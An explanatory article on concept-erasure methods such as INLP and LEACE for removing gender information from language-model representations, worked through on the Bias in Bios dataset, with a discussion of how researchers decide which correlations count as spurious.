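# Deciding which correlations count as spurious in concept erasure and representation debiasing

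## What concept erasure does and which decisions it leaves to people

Concept erasure is a family of machine-learning techniques that edit the numbers a model computes about a text, an image or a person. After the edit, predictors of a specified kind can no longer recover a chosen attribute from those numbers. The attribute is most often gender or race, and the usual purpose is fairness, as when an employer or lender wants a model whose decisions do not depend on either. This use is also called debiasing. Researchers also use these techniques to study how models work, by deleting a concept and observing what changes.

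Good methods for the removal exist. Someone still has to tell them what to remove, from whose records, and at what price in accuracy.

### Representations and probes

A language model turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, called a representation or embedding. BERT, an older language model on which researchers still test most erasure methods, produces 768 numbers for a text. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) also tests a larger DeepSeek model, which produces 4,096. Information such as a person's gender, or whether they are a nurse, is usually spread across many of these numbers.

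To find out whether the vectors contain information about an attribute, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the attribute from the vector alone. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. For gender, it outputs "woman" if the sum passes a threshold and "man" if it does not. Training finds weights that make few mistakes on people whose gender is on record. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) ran such a probe on BERT's vectors for short online biographies. Nobody had trained BERT to record gender, but the probe predicted it correctly 99.32% of the time, compared with 53.52% for always guessing men, the larger group.

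High probe accuracy does not show that a model uses the attribute being probed. *It's How You Ask* (2026) gives an example from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. A linear probe recovered the gender suggested by the name at the end of a message with 71.7% accuracy, and distinguished wording associated with women from wording associated with men with 98.8% accuracy. Changing the wording affected the model's answers, but changing the name did not.

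Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), who introduced the LEACE erasure method, point out that a model can only use a concept if its inputs and internal vectors contain information about it, so removing that information prevents the model from using the concept. In practice, erasure usually guarantees only linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor can predict the concept better than a constant guess. A more flexible predictor may still succeed.

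### The biographies

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar et al., 2020), which introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), names hiring and loan approval as decisions that should not depend on an applicant's race, gender or age. Its main real-world test, like that of most later erasure papers, uses *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov et al., 2019), a dataset built with hiring in mind. The *Bias in Bios* paper starts from the observation that recruiters browse candidates' websites to work out their occupations, and that software could take over this task. If the software does not recognise a surgeon as a surgeon, it is unlikely to put her forward for a surgeon's post.

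The Bias in Bios dataset contains 397,340 English biographies in 28 professions, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers. They were collected by searching a public archive of web pages for text that opens with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. The opening sentence is removed, and the task is to predict the profession from the rest. In the paper's example, the remaining text describes a woman with a degree from Lehigh University and years of experience in weight loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes. The right answer is "nurse", but the text would also fit a surgeon or a dietitian fairly well, and the word "she" changes how likely each profession is.

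Each biography is labeled with a profession, the task label Y that the model is meant to predict, and a gender, the protected attribute Z that the eraser is meant to remove. The researchers inferred gender from pronouns and recorded it as one of two values. Ravfogel and Elazar's team used a smaller copy of the dataset, with 393,423 biographies, because some of the pages had disappeared from the web. The dataset is still in use, and Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham tested their new method on it in October 2026, in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*.

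Deleting gendered words from a text can leave other clues to gender, which is one reason to edit vectors instead. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms", then trained classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text. On a test set with as many women as men in each profession, where chance accuracy is 50%, the better of two classifiers scored 68.2%. Remaining words such as "husband" and "women" served as proxies, which are features that can be used to infer the protected attribute. Deleting every word that correlates with gender would not have been feasible because there were too many.

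The profession classifiers also used gender when it was available. When the researchers removed first names and swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she", leaving the rest of each biography unchanged, between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions changed, depending on the classifier.

### An error, a fact or an injustice

Gender and profession are correlated in this dataset. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019) gives the counts by gender for all 28 professions. Its table has the two gender headings swapped, as is clear from the counts for surgeons and nurses. The figures below correct this, and the percentages are calculated from the counts.

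| Profession | Women | Men | Women as share of the profession | Share of all women | Share of all men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 17,263 | 1,738 | 90.9% | 9.4% | 0.8% |
| Surgeon | 2,023 | 11,637 | 14.8% | 1.1% | 5.4% |
| Software engineer | 1,096 | 5,837 | 15.8% | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Physician | 20,298 | 20,805 | 49.4% | 11.1% | 9.7% |
| Professor | 53,438 | 65,049 | 45.1% | 29.1% | 30.3% |

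The last two columns give base rates, the share of each group for which the task label is positive. For the label "nurse", the base rate is 9.4% among the women and 0.8% among the men. The women's base rate is easily confused with the share of nurses who are women, which is 90.9%.

The correlation may be partly a mistake in the data. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people with online biographies differ from the workforce as a whole, so the table describes a crawl of the web and only indirectly the professions. A better sample would fix that. Akbari and colleagues suggest that the problem may instead lie in the model. When they used DeepSeek's vectors and let the profession labels guide the erasure, they could remove gender with only a mild loss of accuracy on profession. They conclude that the conflict between removing gender and predicting profession reflects what a particular model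 has learned and need not reflect a link in the world. Their result is good evidence that a classifier can tell professions apart without gender, but the counts in the table would be the same whatever model one used.

One can also treat the correlation as a fact. *MUtE* (2026), another recent erasure paper, describes the dataset as showing "severe historical gender-occupation correlations". Using them makes guesses about occupation more accurate, at least on these biographies. With no other information, "nurse" is more than eleven times as likely to be correct for a woman as for a man.

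To argue that worsening an imbalance in a profession is an injustice, De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a principle from political philosophy that people have a duty not to harm others through actions that draw on earlier injustices against them and make those injustices worse. They apply it only when the imbalance itself stems from discrimination. Deciding whether it does requires knowing the history of the profession, such as surgery or nursing, which can't be learned from their dataset of 397,340 biographies.

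More than one of these descriptions can be true of the same numbers, and they call for different remedies. Some experimenters avoid the question of which applies by controlling the correlation themselves. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) resampled the biographies so that half belonged to professors, varied the strength of the link between gender and being a professor in the training data, and removed the link from the test data. This made the correlation misleading by design, but an employer can't control how gender and occupation are linked among next year's applicants.

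### Two measures of fairness

Demographic parity means that each group receives positive decisions at the same rate. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job and the model selects 20 of the women and 30 of the men. The rates are 20% and 30%, so the model misses parity by ten percentage points. This calculation does not take the applicants' qualifications into account.

With 28 professions there are 28 such differences, and researchers combine them differently. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, add them up, while Akbari and colleagues take the average. For the same classifier on the biographies, the sum would be 28 times the average.

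The true-positive-rate gap, or TPR gap, looks only at people who really belong to a class and compares how often the model recognises them. For group g and profession y,

TPR(g, y) = P(prediction = y | group = g, true profession = y),

and the gap is one group's rate minus the other's. One of the classifiers in *Bias in Bios* recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female surgeons, a gap of 16.5 points to the women's disadvantage. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. Out of 1,000 surgeons, then, 146 are women and 854 are men, and the classifier finds about 80 of the women and 606 of the men. A recruiter who relied on it would see a pool of surgeons that is 11.6% female. The researchers also simulated what happens when the people found in one round become the candidates for the next, and the minority kept shrinking. To get one figure for all professions, later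 papers square the gaps, average them and take the square root.

The two measures can conflict because base rates differ between women and men. A classifier that never makes a mistake would recognise every nurse, so its TPR gap for nurses would be zero. But it would label 9.4% of the women and 0.8% of the men as nurses, missing demographic parity by 8.6 points. To reach parity, it would have to miss some of the female nurses, label some men as nurses who are not, or both. Choosing either measure as the target therefore involves a judgement about whether the difference in base rates should count.

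People who apply erasure can make that choice without noticing. Belrose and colleagues prove that once a representation is linearly guarded for gender, every linear predictor gives women and men the same average score. This is a form of demographic parity in average scores, but not necessarily in yes-or-no decisions. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that INLP may correlate with measures such as demographic parity but is not designed to ensure them.

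### What an eraser receives

A basic eraser takes a table of vectors, X, and a column of labels, Z, and returns a rule for changing vectors so that predictors of the stated kind can no longer recover Z. INLP and LEACE both use these inputs but find the rule in different ways. Some versions also use the task label, to protect accuracy or to erase within each profession, but none of these methods takes the reason for removing Z as an input.

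Concept erasure removes whichever concept the labels record, and researchers have applied it to very different ones. Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the internal vectors of large language models, for reasons unrelated to fairness. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* describes removing smiles and glasses from photographs of faces. If someone replaced the column for gender with one recording who holds a nursing licence, the program would run as before and remove the traces of the licence instead.

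Simai and colleagues design their method to remove the sensitive attribute and nothing else. They treat each vector as a combination of the attribute and everything else, and assume that the two are statistically independent. They call this assumption idealised and say that when it fails, no method can both erase the attribute completely and keep all the rest. It fails in the biographies because "everything else" includes the profession, which predicts gender. Any information about gender in the word "nurse" therefore belongs to both parts, so the objective can't settle whether to keep it. People have to decide that based on what the model is for. Simai and colleagues also state in their ethics section that concept erasure "is not a fairness guarantee".

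Whoever applies an eraser therefore has to settle the following questions, or else accept whatever answers the dataset and the software happen to supply:

1. On what grounds is the correlation spurious, meaning one that the model should not use?
2. In which population will the model work? A correlation in the training data may be weaker there, or stronger, or absent.
3. Which differences between groups may a decision rest on, if they are real?
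4. Does the model need the attribute for part of its job, for instance to treat a patient correctly or to let an auditor check for discrimination?
5. Which social categories should the labels use, and who assigns people to them? A column with two genders has no place for anyone who is neither.
6. Which words should lose their association with gender? "Mother" has gender in its meaning and "nurse" does not, but plenty of words are harder to sort.
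7. Should the attribute become unpredictable across the whole population, or only among people who share a task label, such as surgeons compared with other surgeons?
8. How much accuracy is the erasure worth, and who bears the loss?
9. What does the law allow, and who has the standing to decide the rest?

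## How INLP and LEACE remove a concept

INLP and LEACE both remove certain directions from a model's vectors so that a linear predictor can no longer separate the groups. INLP finds these directions by training one classifier after another, while LEACE computes them in a single step from averages.

A four-person dataset from the *LEACE* paper shows the difference. Each person is represented by two numbers instead of BERT's 768. Persons 1 and 2 belong to group A and have the vectors (1, 2) and (−1, 0). Persons 3 and 4 belong to group B and have (1, 0) and (−1, −2). Subtracting the first number from the second gives 1 for everyone in group A and −1 for everyone in group B, so the result identifies the group.

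### INLP, round by round

Each round of iterative nullspace projection has two steps, and a test decides whether to run another round:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict Z from the vectors, and take its list of weights, w.
2. Project every vector onto the nullspace of w, the set of vectors for which the weighted sum w·x is zero. If w has length 1, this means replacing x with x − (w·x)w.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors. If it predicts Z better than always guessing the largest group, project again with its weights. Otherwise stop.

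After the projection, the first classifier gives everyone the same score, so it can no longer predict the concept. The rest of each vector stays the same. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the distance between two vectors changes by no more than the difference between their scores. If the classifier gave two people the same score before the projection, their vectors stay the same distance apart.

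The rounds combine into one matrix. With I as the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and wᵢ as the weights from round i,

g(x) = Pₙ … P₂P₁x, where Pᵢ = I − wᵢwᵢᵀ.

Treating a new person's vector takes one multiplication and does not require knowing that person's group.

For the four people, the classifier that separates the groups by the widest margin has weights (−0.71, 0.71), so in effect it subtracts the first number from the second. Projection moves group A to (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and group B to (0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5). The old rule no longer works, but assigning people above (1, 1) to group A and everyone else to group B still gets three of the four right. One projection was not enough because the sum of the two numbers also contains information about the group, averaging 1 in group A and −1 in group B. A second round removes the sum too. Because these vectors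 have only two dimensions, everyone ends up at (0, 0), and all other information about them is lost.

Real vectors have more dimensions, but the same thing happens. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) trace part of the problem to the support vector machine, the classifier mainly used in the INLP paper. Its boundary depends largely on the points in each group nearest the other group, and points in the interior have little effect, so removing the direction it finds can leave most of the two groups well separated.

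Choosing the directions by hand removes less of the concept. Ravfogel's team compared the two approaches on GloVe, a collection of word vectors with one fixed vector per word. A linear classifier could tell male-leaning from female-leaning words with 54.4% accuracy after ten rounds of INLP, but with 80.7% accuracy after the team removed ten directions defined by word pairs such as "woman" and "man".

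Each round of INLP removes one dimension when Z has two values, so the number of rounds determines how much of the vector is lost. In their main experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues fixed the number in advance at 35 rounds for the word vectors and 100, 150 or 300 for the biographies, depending on the type of vector. The 300 rounds were for BERT and left 468 of its 768 dimensions. They admit that their choice in one experiment was somewhat arbitrary and suggest using the number of rounds to trade accuracy against the TPR gap.

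### Why equal means are enough

LEACE needs no rounds because of a theorem that a set of vectors is linearly guarded exactly when every group has the same mean vector. The four people's vectors don't meet this condition, since group A's mean is (0, 1) and group B's is (0, −1).

A linear predictor's score is a weighted sum, so a group's average score equals the score of the group's average vector. Groups with the same average vector therefore get the same average score, which is the form of demographic parity described earlier.

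The proof then has to show that such a predictor can't beat a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues measure its mistakes with a convex loss, a penalty whose curve never bends downward, such as the squared error and cross-entropy commonly used in training. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss is at least as large as it would be if each person's vector were replaced by the mean of their group. When the group means are all equal, that replacement would give everyone the same vector, so the predictor could do no better than a constant guess.

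The theorem also holds in reverse. If the means differ, some linear predictor achieves a lower cross-entropy than any constant guess.

Equal means are also the same thing as zero covariance between X and Z. Let Zⱼ be 1 for members of group j and 0 for everyone else, let Xᵢ be the i-th number in the vector, and let E stand for an average. Then

Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Z = j) × (E[Xᵢ | Z = j] − E[Xᵢ]).

Every group has members, so P(Z = j) is above zero. The covariance is therefore zero only if the group's average equals the overall average.

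The covariances between X and Z form a matrix C. An affine map multiplies each vector by a fixed matrix P and adds a fixed vector b, which changes the covariances from C to PC. The map therefore achieves linear guardedness exactly when PC = 0.

### The LEACE formula

Many matrices satisfy PC = 0, including the one that turns every vector into zeros. LEACE uses the one that moves the vectors least on average:

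r(x) = x − W⁻¹QW(x − μ).

Here μ is the mean of all the vectors, and W and Q are matrices computed from the sample. Reading from right to left, the formula works as follows:

1. **Whitening.** Subtract the mean and multiply by W = S^(−1/2), where S is the covariance matrix of X. The numbers in the whitened vectors are uncorrelated, and the vectors vary equally in every direction. If X doesn't vary at all in some direction, W has no inverse, and a pseudoinverse takes the place of W⁻¹.
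2. **Projection.** Apply Q, which keeps only the part of the whitened vector lying in the directions that covary with Z. These are the directions spanned by the columns of WC.
3. **Unwhitening.** Multiply by W⁻¹ to return that part to the original units. Subtracting it from x completes the edit.

For the four people, μ is (0, 0). The two numbers have variances of 1 and 2 and a covariance of 1. With group A coded as +1 and group B as −1, C is (0, 1). The whitening matrix W has rows (1.34, −0.45) and (−0.45, 0.89).

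Person 1 has the vector (1, 2), which whitening turns into (0.45, 1.34). The direction to remove is WC = (−0.45, 0.89), which has length 1. Person 1's component along it is 0.45 × (−0.45) + 1.34 × 0.89, or 1 after rounding, so the part to remove is also (−0.45, 0.89). Unwhitening turns that part into (0, 1), and subtracting this from (1, 2) leaves (1, 1).

The same calculation subtracts (0, 1) from person 2's vector and adds it to those of persons 3 and 4. After LEACE, everyone's second number equals their first. Persons 1 and 3 now have identical vectors, as do persons 2 and 4, and each pair has one member from each group.

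Haghighatkhah's team proposed a simpler alternative, Mean Projection, which removes the direction of the difference between the two group means. In this example, that sets the second number to zero. The table compares the results. The mean squared edit is the squared distance each vector moves, averaged over the four people.

| Method | Person 1 (A) | Person 2 (A) | Person 3 (B) | Person 4 (B) | Best linear accuracy | Mean squared edit |
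|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, −2) | 100% | 0 |
| INLP, one round | (1.5, 1.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−1.5, −1.5) | 75% | 0.5 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 50% | 3 |
| Mean Projection | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 50% | 2 |
| LEACE | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 50% | 1 |

LEACE makes a smaller edit than Mean Projection because it uses the correlation between the two numbers. The first number contains no information about the group but helps predict the second, so LEACE uses it to preserve part of what erasure would otherwise remove. This advantage disappears when there are no such correlations. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that removing the mean-difference direction gives the same result as LEACE when the vectors are centred and whitened.

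### In what sense the edit is the smallest

Among all affine maps that achieve linear guardedness, LEACE changes the representations least, measured by mean squared distance. This remains true under other distance measures, such as those that give some directions more weight than others.

LEACE minimizes the average size of the edit, so the edit to any one person's vector may not be the smallest possible. LEACE can also lengthen vectors. In early experiments, Belrose and colleagues found that at certain layers of some language models, the vectors grew until the output was no longer a valid number. They fixed this by blending LEACE with a projection that cannot lengthen vectors.

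Someone who knows Z for every person, including new ones, can make a smaller edit than LEACE by subtracting from each person's vector the difference between their group's mean and the overall mean. LEACE is the best affine map when Z is known only for the sample, which is the more common case.

A small edit can still remove information the task needs, because the formula doesn't use the task label Y. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* introduces SPLICE, which requires PD = D as well as PC = 0, where D is the covariance between X and Y. This leaves the covariance between the vectors and the task label, such as profession, unchanged.

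The same paper proves that these refinements don't change the predictions of a new linear classifier trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), as long as the projections remove the same directions. In the example, a new classifier can learn as much from (1, 0) and (−1, 0) as from (1, 1) and (−1, −1). But an existing classifier that relies on the second number would fail on Mean Projection's output and might still work on LEACE's. The size of the edit therefore matters when the later parts of the model stay fixed, as they usually do in large language models because retraining is expensive.

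### How much each method removes

The *LEACE* paper compares the two methods by using them to erase parts of speech from BERT. The researchers took sentences in which each word was labeled with one of 18 tags, erased the tags from one layer at a time and measured how well the model could still fill in missing words. They ran 20 rounds of INLP, each removing 18 dimensions, for a total of 360 out of 768. A classifier could still predict the tags better than by guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions and left no information about the tags that a linear predictor could use. Removing 17 is enough because each word has exactly one tag, so the first 17 labels determine the last.

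The choice of method changed which layer of BERT appeared to rely most heavily on parts of speech. Erasing the part-of-speech tags did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. The LEACE result is more credible, because INLP removed nearly half of a layer's dimensions, which would probably harm the model whatever they represented.

Even methods that remove the same number of dimensions can harm a model by different amounts. The same researchers erased parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, and measured its error in predicting text, in bits per byte. The error was 0.69 for the unedited model and stayed the same when they removed random directions. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with spectral attribute removal (SAL), which also guarantees linear guardedness but ignores correlations among the numbers in a representation. Someone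 who had used only SAL would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that one Mean Projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from word vectors to 50.6%, while INLP needed 14 rounds to reach that level. Mean Projection also changed only 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours they checked (three for each of 40 random words), while INLP changed 43.

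An improvement that had seemed to favour INLP apparently came from having fewer dimensions and had little to do with gender. After 35 rounds of INLP, the correlation between word-vector similarities and human judgements rose from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah's team got 0.478 on average when they followed Mean Projection with 34 projections in random directions.

### What the guarantee does not cover

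Linear guardedness limits how far a linear predictor can lower its average penalty, but the predictor can still be right more often than chance. Suppose each person's vector is a single number. Group A has −1, −1 and 2, and group B has 1, 1 and −2. Both means are zero, so LEACE would change nothing, but the rule "positive means B" gets four of the six people right. Haghighatkhah's team recognised that a few outliers can distort Mean Projection in this way and designed a variant that uses a multidimensional median. The variant has a guarantee about the number of misclassified points, but it is too slow to compute exactly for vectors with hundreds of dimensions.

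Nonlinear predictors can do better still. In the six-person example, a rule with three cut-offs identifies everyone's group correctly. After 35 rounds of INLP on the word vectors, a linear classifier identified gender with 49.3% accuracy, but a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, reached 85.0%. The MLP's accuracy was 81.6% after Mean Projection. A different nonlinear classifier did no better than chance on the INLP vectors, so one classifier's failure is weak evidence that the information is gone. When erasure takes place in the middle of a deep network, the later layers are themselves nonlinear predictors and may be able to recover the concept.

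The guarantee also applies only to data like the fitting sample. In the four-person example, LEACE copies the first number into the second, which is harmless because the groups have the same average first number. If group A's first numbers were higher among next year's applicants, the same rule would leave that difference in place and copy it into the second number. Ravfogel and colleagues and Haghighatkhah and colleagues warn that their methods depend on representative data, but neither team measured what happens without it. Even within the fitting sample, the groups can have equal means overall but different means among nurses.

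Nonlinear erasers aim for statistical independence, a stronger condition under which the groups' vectors have the same distribution and not just the same mean. Earlier attempts expanded the vectors into a richer set of features and erased the attribute linearly there. Akbari and colleagues point out that this protects only against predictors that are linear in those features. The methods of 2025 and 2026 differ mainly in the kind of edit they allow and in how they try to keep other information. Saillenfest and Lemberger still use a projection, but they search for one that makes the groups' distributions match, and the user chooses how many dimensions to keep. Akbari's team trains a series of small neural networks, each of which reduces a measure of statistical dependence on Z while preserving dependence on the original vector and, if available, the task label. Simai and colleagues train one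 network to produce the erased vector and a second to rebuild the original from that vector plus the person's group, so the erased vector has to contain everything except the group.

None of these methods has a guarantee as strong as LEACE's. Simai's team proves that no predictor could recover the concept if reconstruction and independence were both perfect, but training on a finite sample may achieve neither. On BERT's vectors for the biographies, their method reduced a probe's accuracy on gender to about 56%, close to the 53.5% it would get by always guessing "man". Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can stop every nonlinear predictor without damaging other information, unless its users know in detail how the data were generated.

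### What people have to supply

INLP leaves four choices to the person running it, and LEACE leaves three. Each choice enters the formulas at a definite point.

| Choice | INLP: g(x) = Pₙ … P₂P₁x | LEACE: r(x) = x − W⁻¹QW(x − μ) |
|---|---|---|
| The sample | Supplies the training data for every wᵢ | Determines μ, W and C, which are all computed from averages over the sample |
| The labels | Are what each classifier learns to predict, and so shape every wᵢ | Enter only through C, and from there into Q |
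| The place in the network | Decides which vector x is | Decides which vector x is |
| The stopping rule | Sets n, the number of rounds | Is unnecessary, as C fixes the number of dimensions removed |

Using a different sample of people can change μ, W and Q in the LEACE formula, whereas labeling the same people for another attribute instead of gender changes only Q.

The labels may come from a model. For the word-vector experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues took the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she" and labeled the 7,500 words furthest in each direction as male or female. Those labels then determined what INLP removed. The neural network's 85.0% accuracy is measured against the same labels, so it shows how well a word's original position between "he" and "she" can be recovered, which is only part of what people might mean by gender.

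The INLP team trains the whole network on its task, freezes everything before the final layer, erases Z from the final layer's input and retrains that layer. Erasing Z at every layer takes more care because a change in one layer alters the vectors in all later ones. Belrose's team therefore fits LEACE to the first layer, passes the edited vectors to the second, fits LEACE again there and continues through the last layer.

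LEACE has no number of rounds to set, but whoever chooses the categories still influences how much it removes. With k groups, C has at most k − 1 independent columns, so LEACE removes at most k − 1 dimensions. It removes one dimension for a gender column with two values and up to five for a race column with six.

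## What researchers mean by a spurious correlation

### The statistical meaning

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable affects the other. It may be a coincidence in a limited sample, or a third variable may affect both. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, illustrate both cases with the moon. The moon's phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so tides and moonlight are correlated, although changing the tides would not change the moonlight. In their other example, the correlation between the moon's phase and air pollution is a coincidence that a new sample corrects.

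A correlation can be spurious in the statistical sense and still be useful. The correlation between tides and moonlight is stable, for example, so a model could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness of the night. The correlation doesn't show what would happen if someone changed one of the variables, but that may not matter if the model is only used for prediction.

The direct test of causation is to change one variable, X, and see whether another, Y, changes. Machine-learning researchers can rarely do this, because they usually have a fixed set of records. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), which studies the stored experience of AI agents, instead measures the association between X and Y with and without holding a third variable, C, fixed. If the association is significant at first but indistinguishable from zero once C is held fixed, C can explain it. As a stronger check, the paper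 also edits the dataset to break the suspected link, and counts the correlation as spurious only if both methods agree.

Researchers still have to identify C and know how it is connected to X and Y, because holding a common cause fixed removes a spurious correlation, but holding a shared effect fixed can create one. Appearing in a dataset can be a shared effect. If gender and profession both influence who has a biography online, they could be correlated among the biographies even if they were unrelated in the workforce.

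### What machine-learning papers mean

Bell and Wang studied how machine-learning researchers use the word "spurious". They searched Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and kept the 713 papers that had at least one citation and a free PDF. They screened a random 200 by hand, kept 49, and added 16 frequently cited works from the bibliographies. They each coded these 65 papers independently, then compared their readings and refined a shared codebook. With a research assistant, they went through the other 513 and kept 222 more, for a total of 287.

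Few of these papers used the statistical definition. Most judged a correlation by its practical effects, using one or more of four criteria that Bell and Wang call "pragmatic frames".

| Ground for calling a correlation spurious | Papers | Share of the 287 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability: it does not hold in new data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance: it has no bearing on the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness: using it does social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% |
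| Human-likeness: a person doing the task would not use it | 53 | 18% |
| Causal definition | 12 | 4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a paper can cite more than one ground. The search terms may have led to an undercount of papers that cite harm, since a paper on fairness can discuss the same problem under the name "bias".

**Generalizability.** A classifier trained on photographs of cows in pastures and camels in deserts may mislabel a cow on sand as a camel, because the background predicted the animal in the training data but doesn't elsewhere. No correlation holds in every imaginable dataset, and one that holds in photographs from another city may fail in photographs from another continent. Researchers therefore need to say which new data they have in mind, but Bell and Wang found that they rarely do.

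**Relevance.** In Waterbirds, a widely used test set, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Its designers assumed that the background is irrelevant to what kind of bird it is. Bell and Wang object that researchers leave "relevant" undefined, and that the available labels often determine what counts as relevant. For example, one photograph in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, shows a person posing with a fish. The correct label is "tench", and "angler" is not among the 1,000 options, so everything except the fish counts as irrelevant, including the person.

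Some researchers use **human-likeness** as the standard and call a correlation spurious if people don't rely on it. For example, image classifiers often rely on the texture of an animal's fur, while people rely on its shape. This standard requires a good account of how people see, but most psychological research comes from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and some findings about visual perception differ substantially elsewhere. Imitating people is also a doubtful aim for developers who want software to diagnose better than a doctor or to avoid human prejudice.

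**Harmfulness.** Online abuse often targets minorities, so mentions of these groups predict toxic comments, and the correlation is stable. A moderation system that uses it will also penalise harmless comments containing words such as "gay" or "lesbian". This criterion is weakened by disagreement among researchers about what counts as harm. Some object to any use of a protected attribute, whether or not anyone suffers. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of the images of blond people show women, and classifiers trained to recognise blond hair tend to use gender as well. Bell and Wang think this correlation is unlikely to do significant harm. *DDB* (2025) nevertheless treats it as spurious because hair colour determines the label and gender does not.

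### A model that uses gender to predict "nurse"

Most of the nurses in the biographies are women, so a classifier can use gender to predict who is a nurse. Whether that correlation counts as spurious depends on the standard used to judge it.

| Standard | Verdict | What someone would need to know or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Causal definition | Not spurious if gender affects who becomes a nurse | How people enter nursing, and what it means to "change" someone's gender |
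| Generalizability | Not spurious wherever women are still far more likely than men to be nurses | The figures for the population in which the model will work |
| Relevance | Spurious if the task is to recognise nurses by their training and work, but not if any clue is allowed | What the task is |
| Human-likeness | Spurious if the model should imitate a reader who considers only qualifications, but not if it should imitate one who guesses from "she" | Whom to imitate, and how they actually decide |
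| Harmfulness | Spurious if it leads recruiters to overlook male nurses or female surgeons, for example | Who acts on the predictions, what the mistakes do to people, and which harms count |

If schools, families or employers steer women towards nursing, then gender affects who becomes a nurse, and under the causal definition the correlation is not spurious in the statistical sense. De-Arteaga and colleagues hold that such discrimination makes it unjust to worsen the imbalance. The discrimination therefore supports the moral objection to the correlation but undermines the statistical one. An employer who calls the correlation spurious because of this discrimination must mean that the correlation is harmful.

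Bell and Wang note that most nurses worldwide are women, so the correlation between nursing and gender reflects a fairly stable fact. Generalizability, the most common ground in the literature for calling a correlation spurious, therefore gives little support for erasing gender in this case. They still think one could rightly criticise an image generator for reinforcing a stereotype if it responds to "nurse" almost entirely with women. Someone who judges correlations by harm has to decide whether to show occupations as they are or as they could be.

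Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness seems to be "in the eye of the beholder". The choice of standard does depend on who is judging, but some of the judgments that follow from it do not. For example, once an employer has chosen generalizability as the standard and named a population, anyone with the figures can check whether a correlation counts as spurious.

### Why the data cannot settle the question

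A purely statistical rule would avoid these choices. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose one for tasks that require understanding language: every correlation between a label and a single simple feature, such as a word, is spurious. Most film reviews that contain "amazing" are positive, but a competent reader knows that the word can also appear in a negation or a sarcastic remark, and judges it in context. In an ideal dataset, therefore, no word would predict the label by itself. With two labels, each word would appear equally often with both, and the following statistic measures the departure from that ideal:

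z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25/n).

Here n is the number of times the word appears and p̂ is the share of those appearances that have a given label. A word that appears 100 times, 60 of them in positive reviews, has the same z of 2 as a word that appears 10,000 times, 5,100 of them in positive reviews. The test therefore detects very slight correlations in a large dataset. When Gardner's team applied a three-label version to a collection of sentence pairs, the test flagged even "for" and "to".

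The rule still requires judgement. Gardner and colleagues admit that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary. They also say that using the word "amazing" is helpful if the goal is to classify film reviews accurately, but misleading if the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) tests the rule on a toy example of restaurant reviews. Each review names a food and says, for example, that it was or wasn't delicious. Suppose that out of 100 reviews, 40 praise pizza, 10 criticise pizza, 10 praise sushi and 40 criticise sushi. A review that mentions pizza is then positive 80% of the time. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in any one review would leave its sentiment unchanged, because the sentiment depends only on the rest of the sentence.

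A label can also depend on a feature without correlating with it. Suppose these four endings are equally common:

| Ending | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| was delicious | Positive |
| was not disappointing | Positive |
| was disappointing | Negative |
| was not delicious | Negative |

"Delicious" and "not" each appear in one positive and one negative ending. Neither word predicts the sentiment by itself, so Gardner's test would not flag either one. But adding or removing "not", or swapping "delicious" for "disappointing", reverses the sentiment.

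Suppose equal numbers of women and men apply to each of two hospital wards, and the hospital hires only women for one ward and only men for the other, ten for each. Across the hospital, gender and being hired are uncorrelated, although every decision depended on gender.

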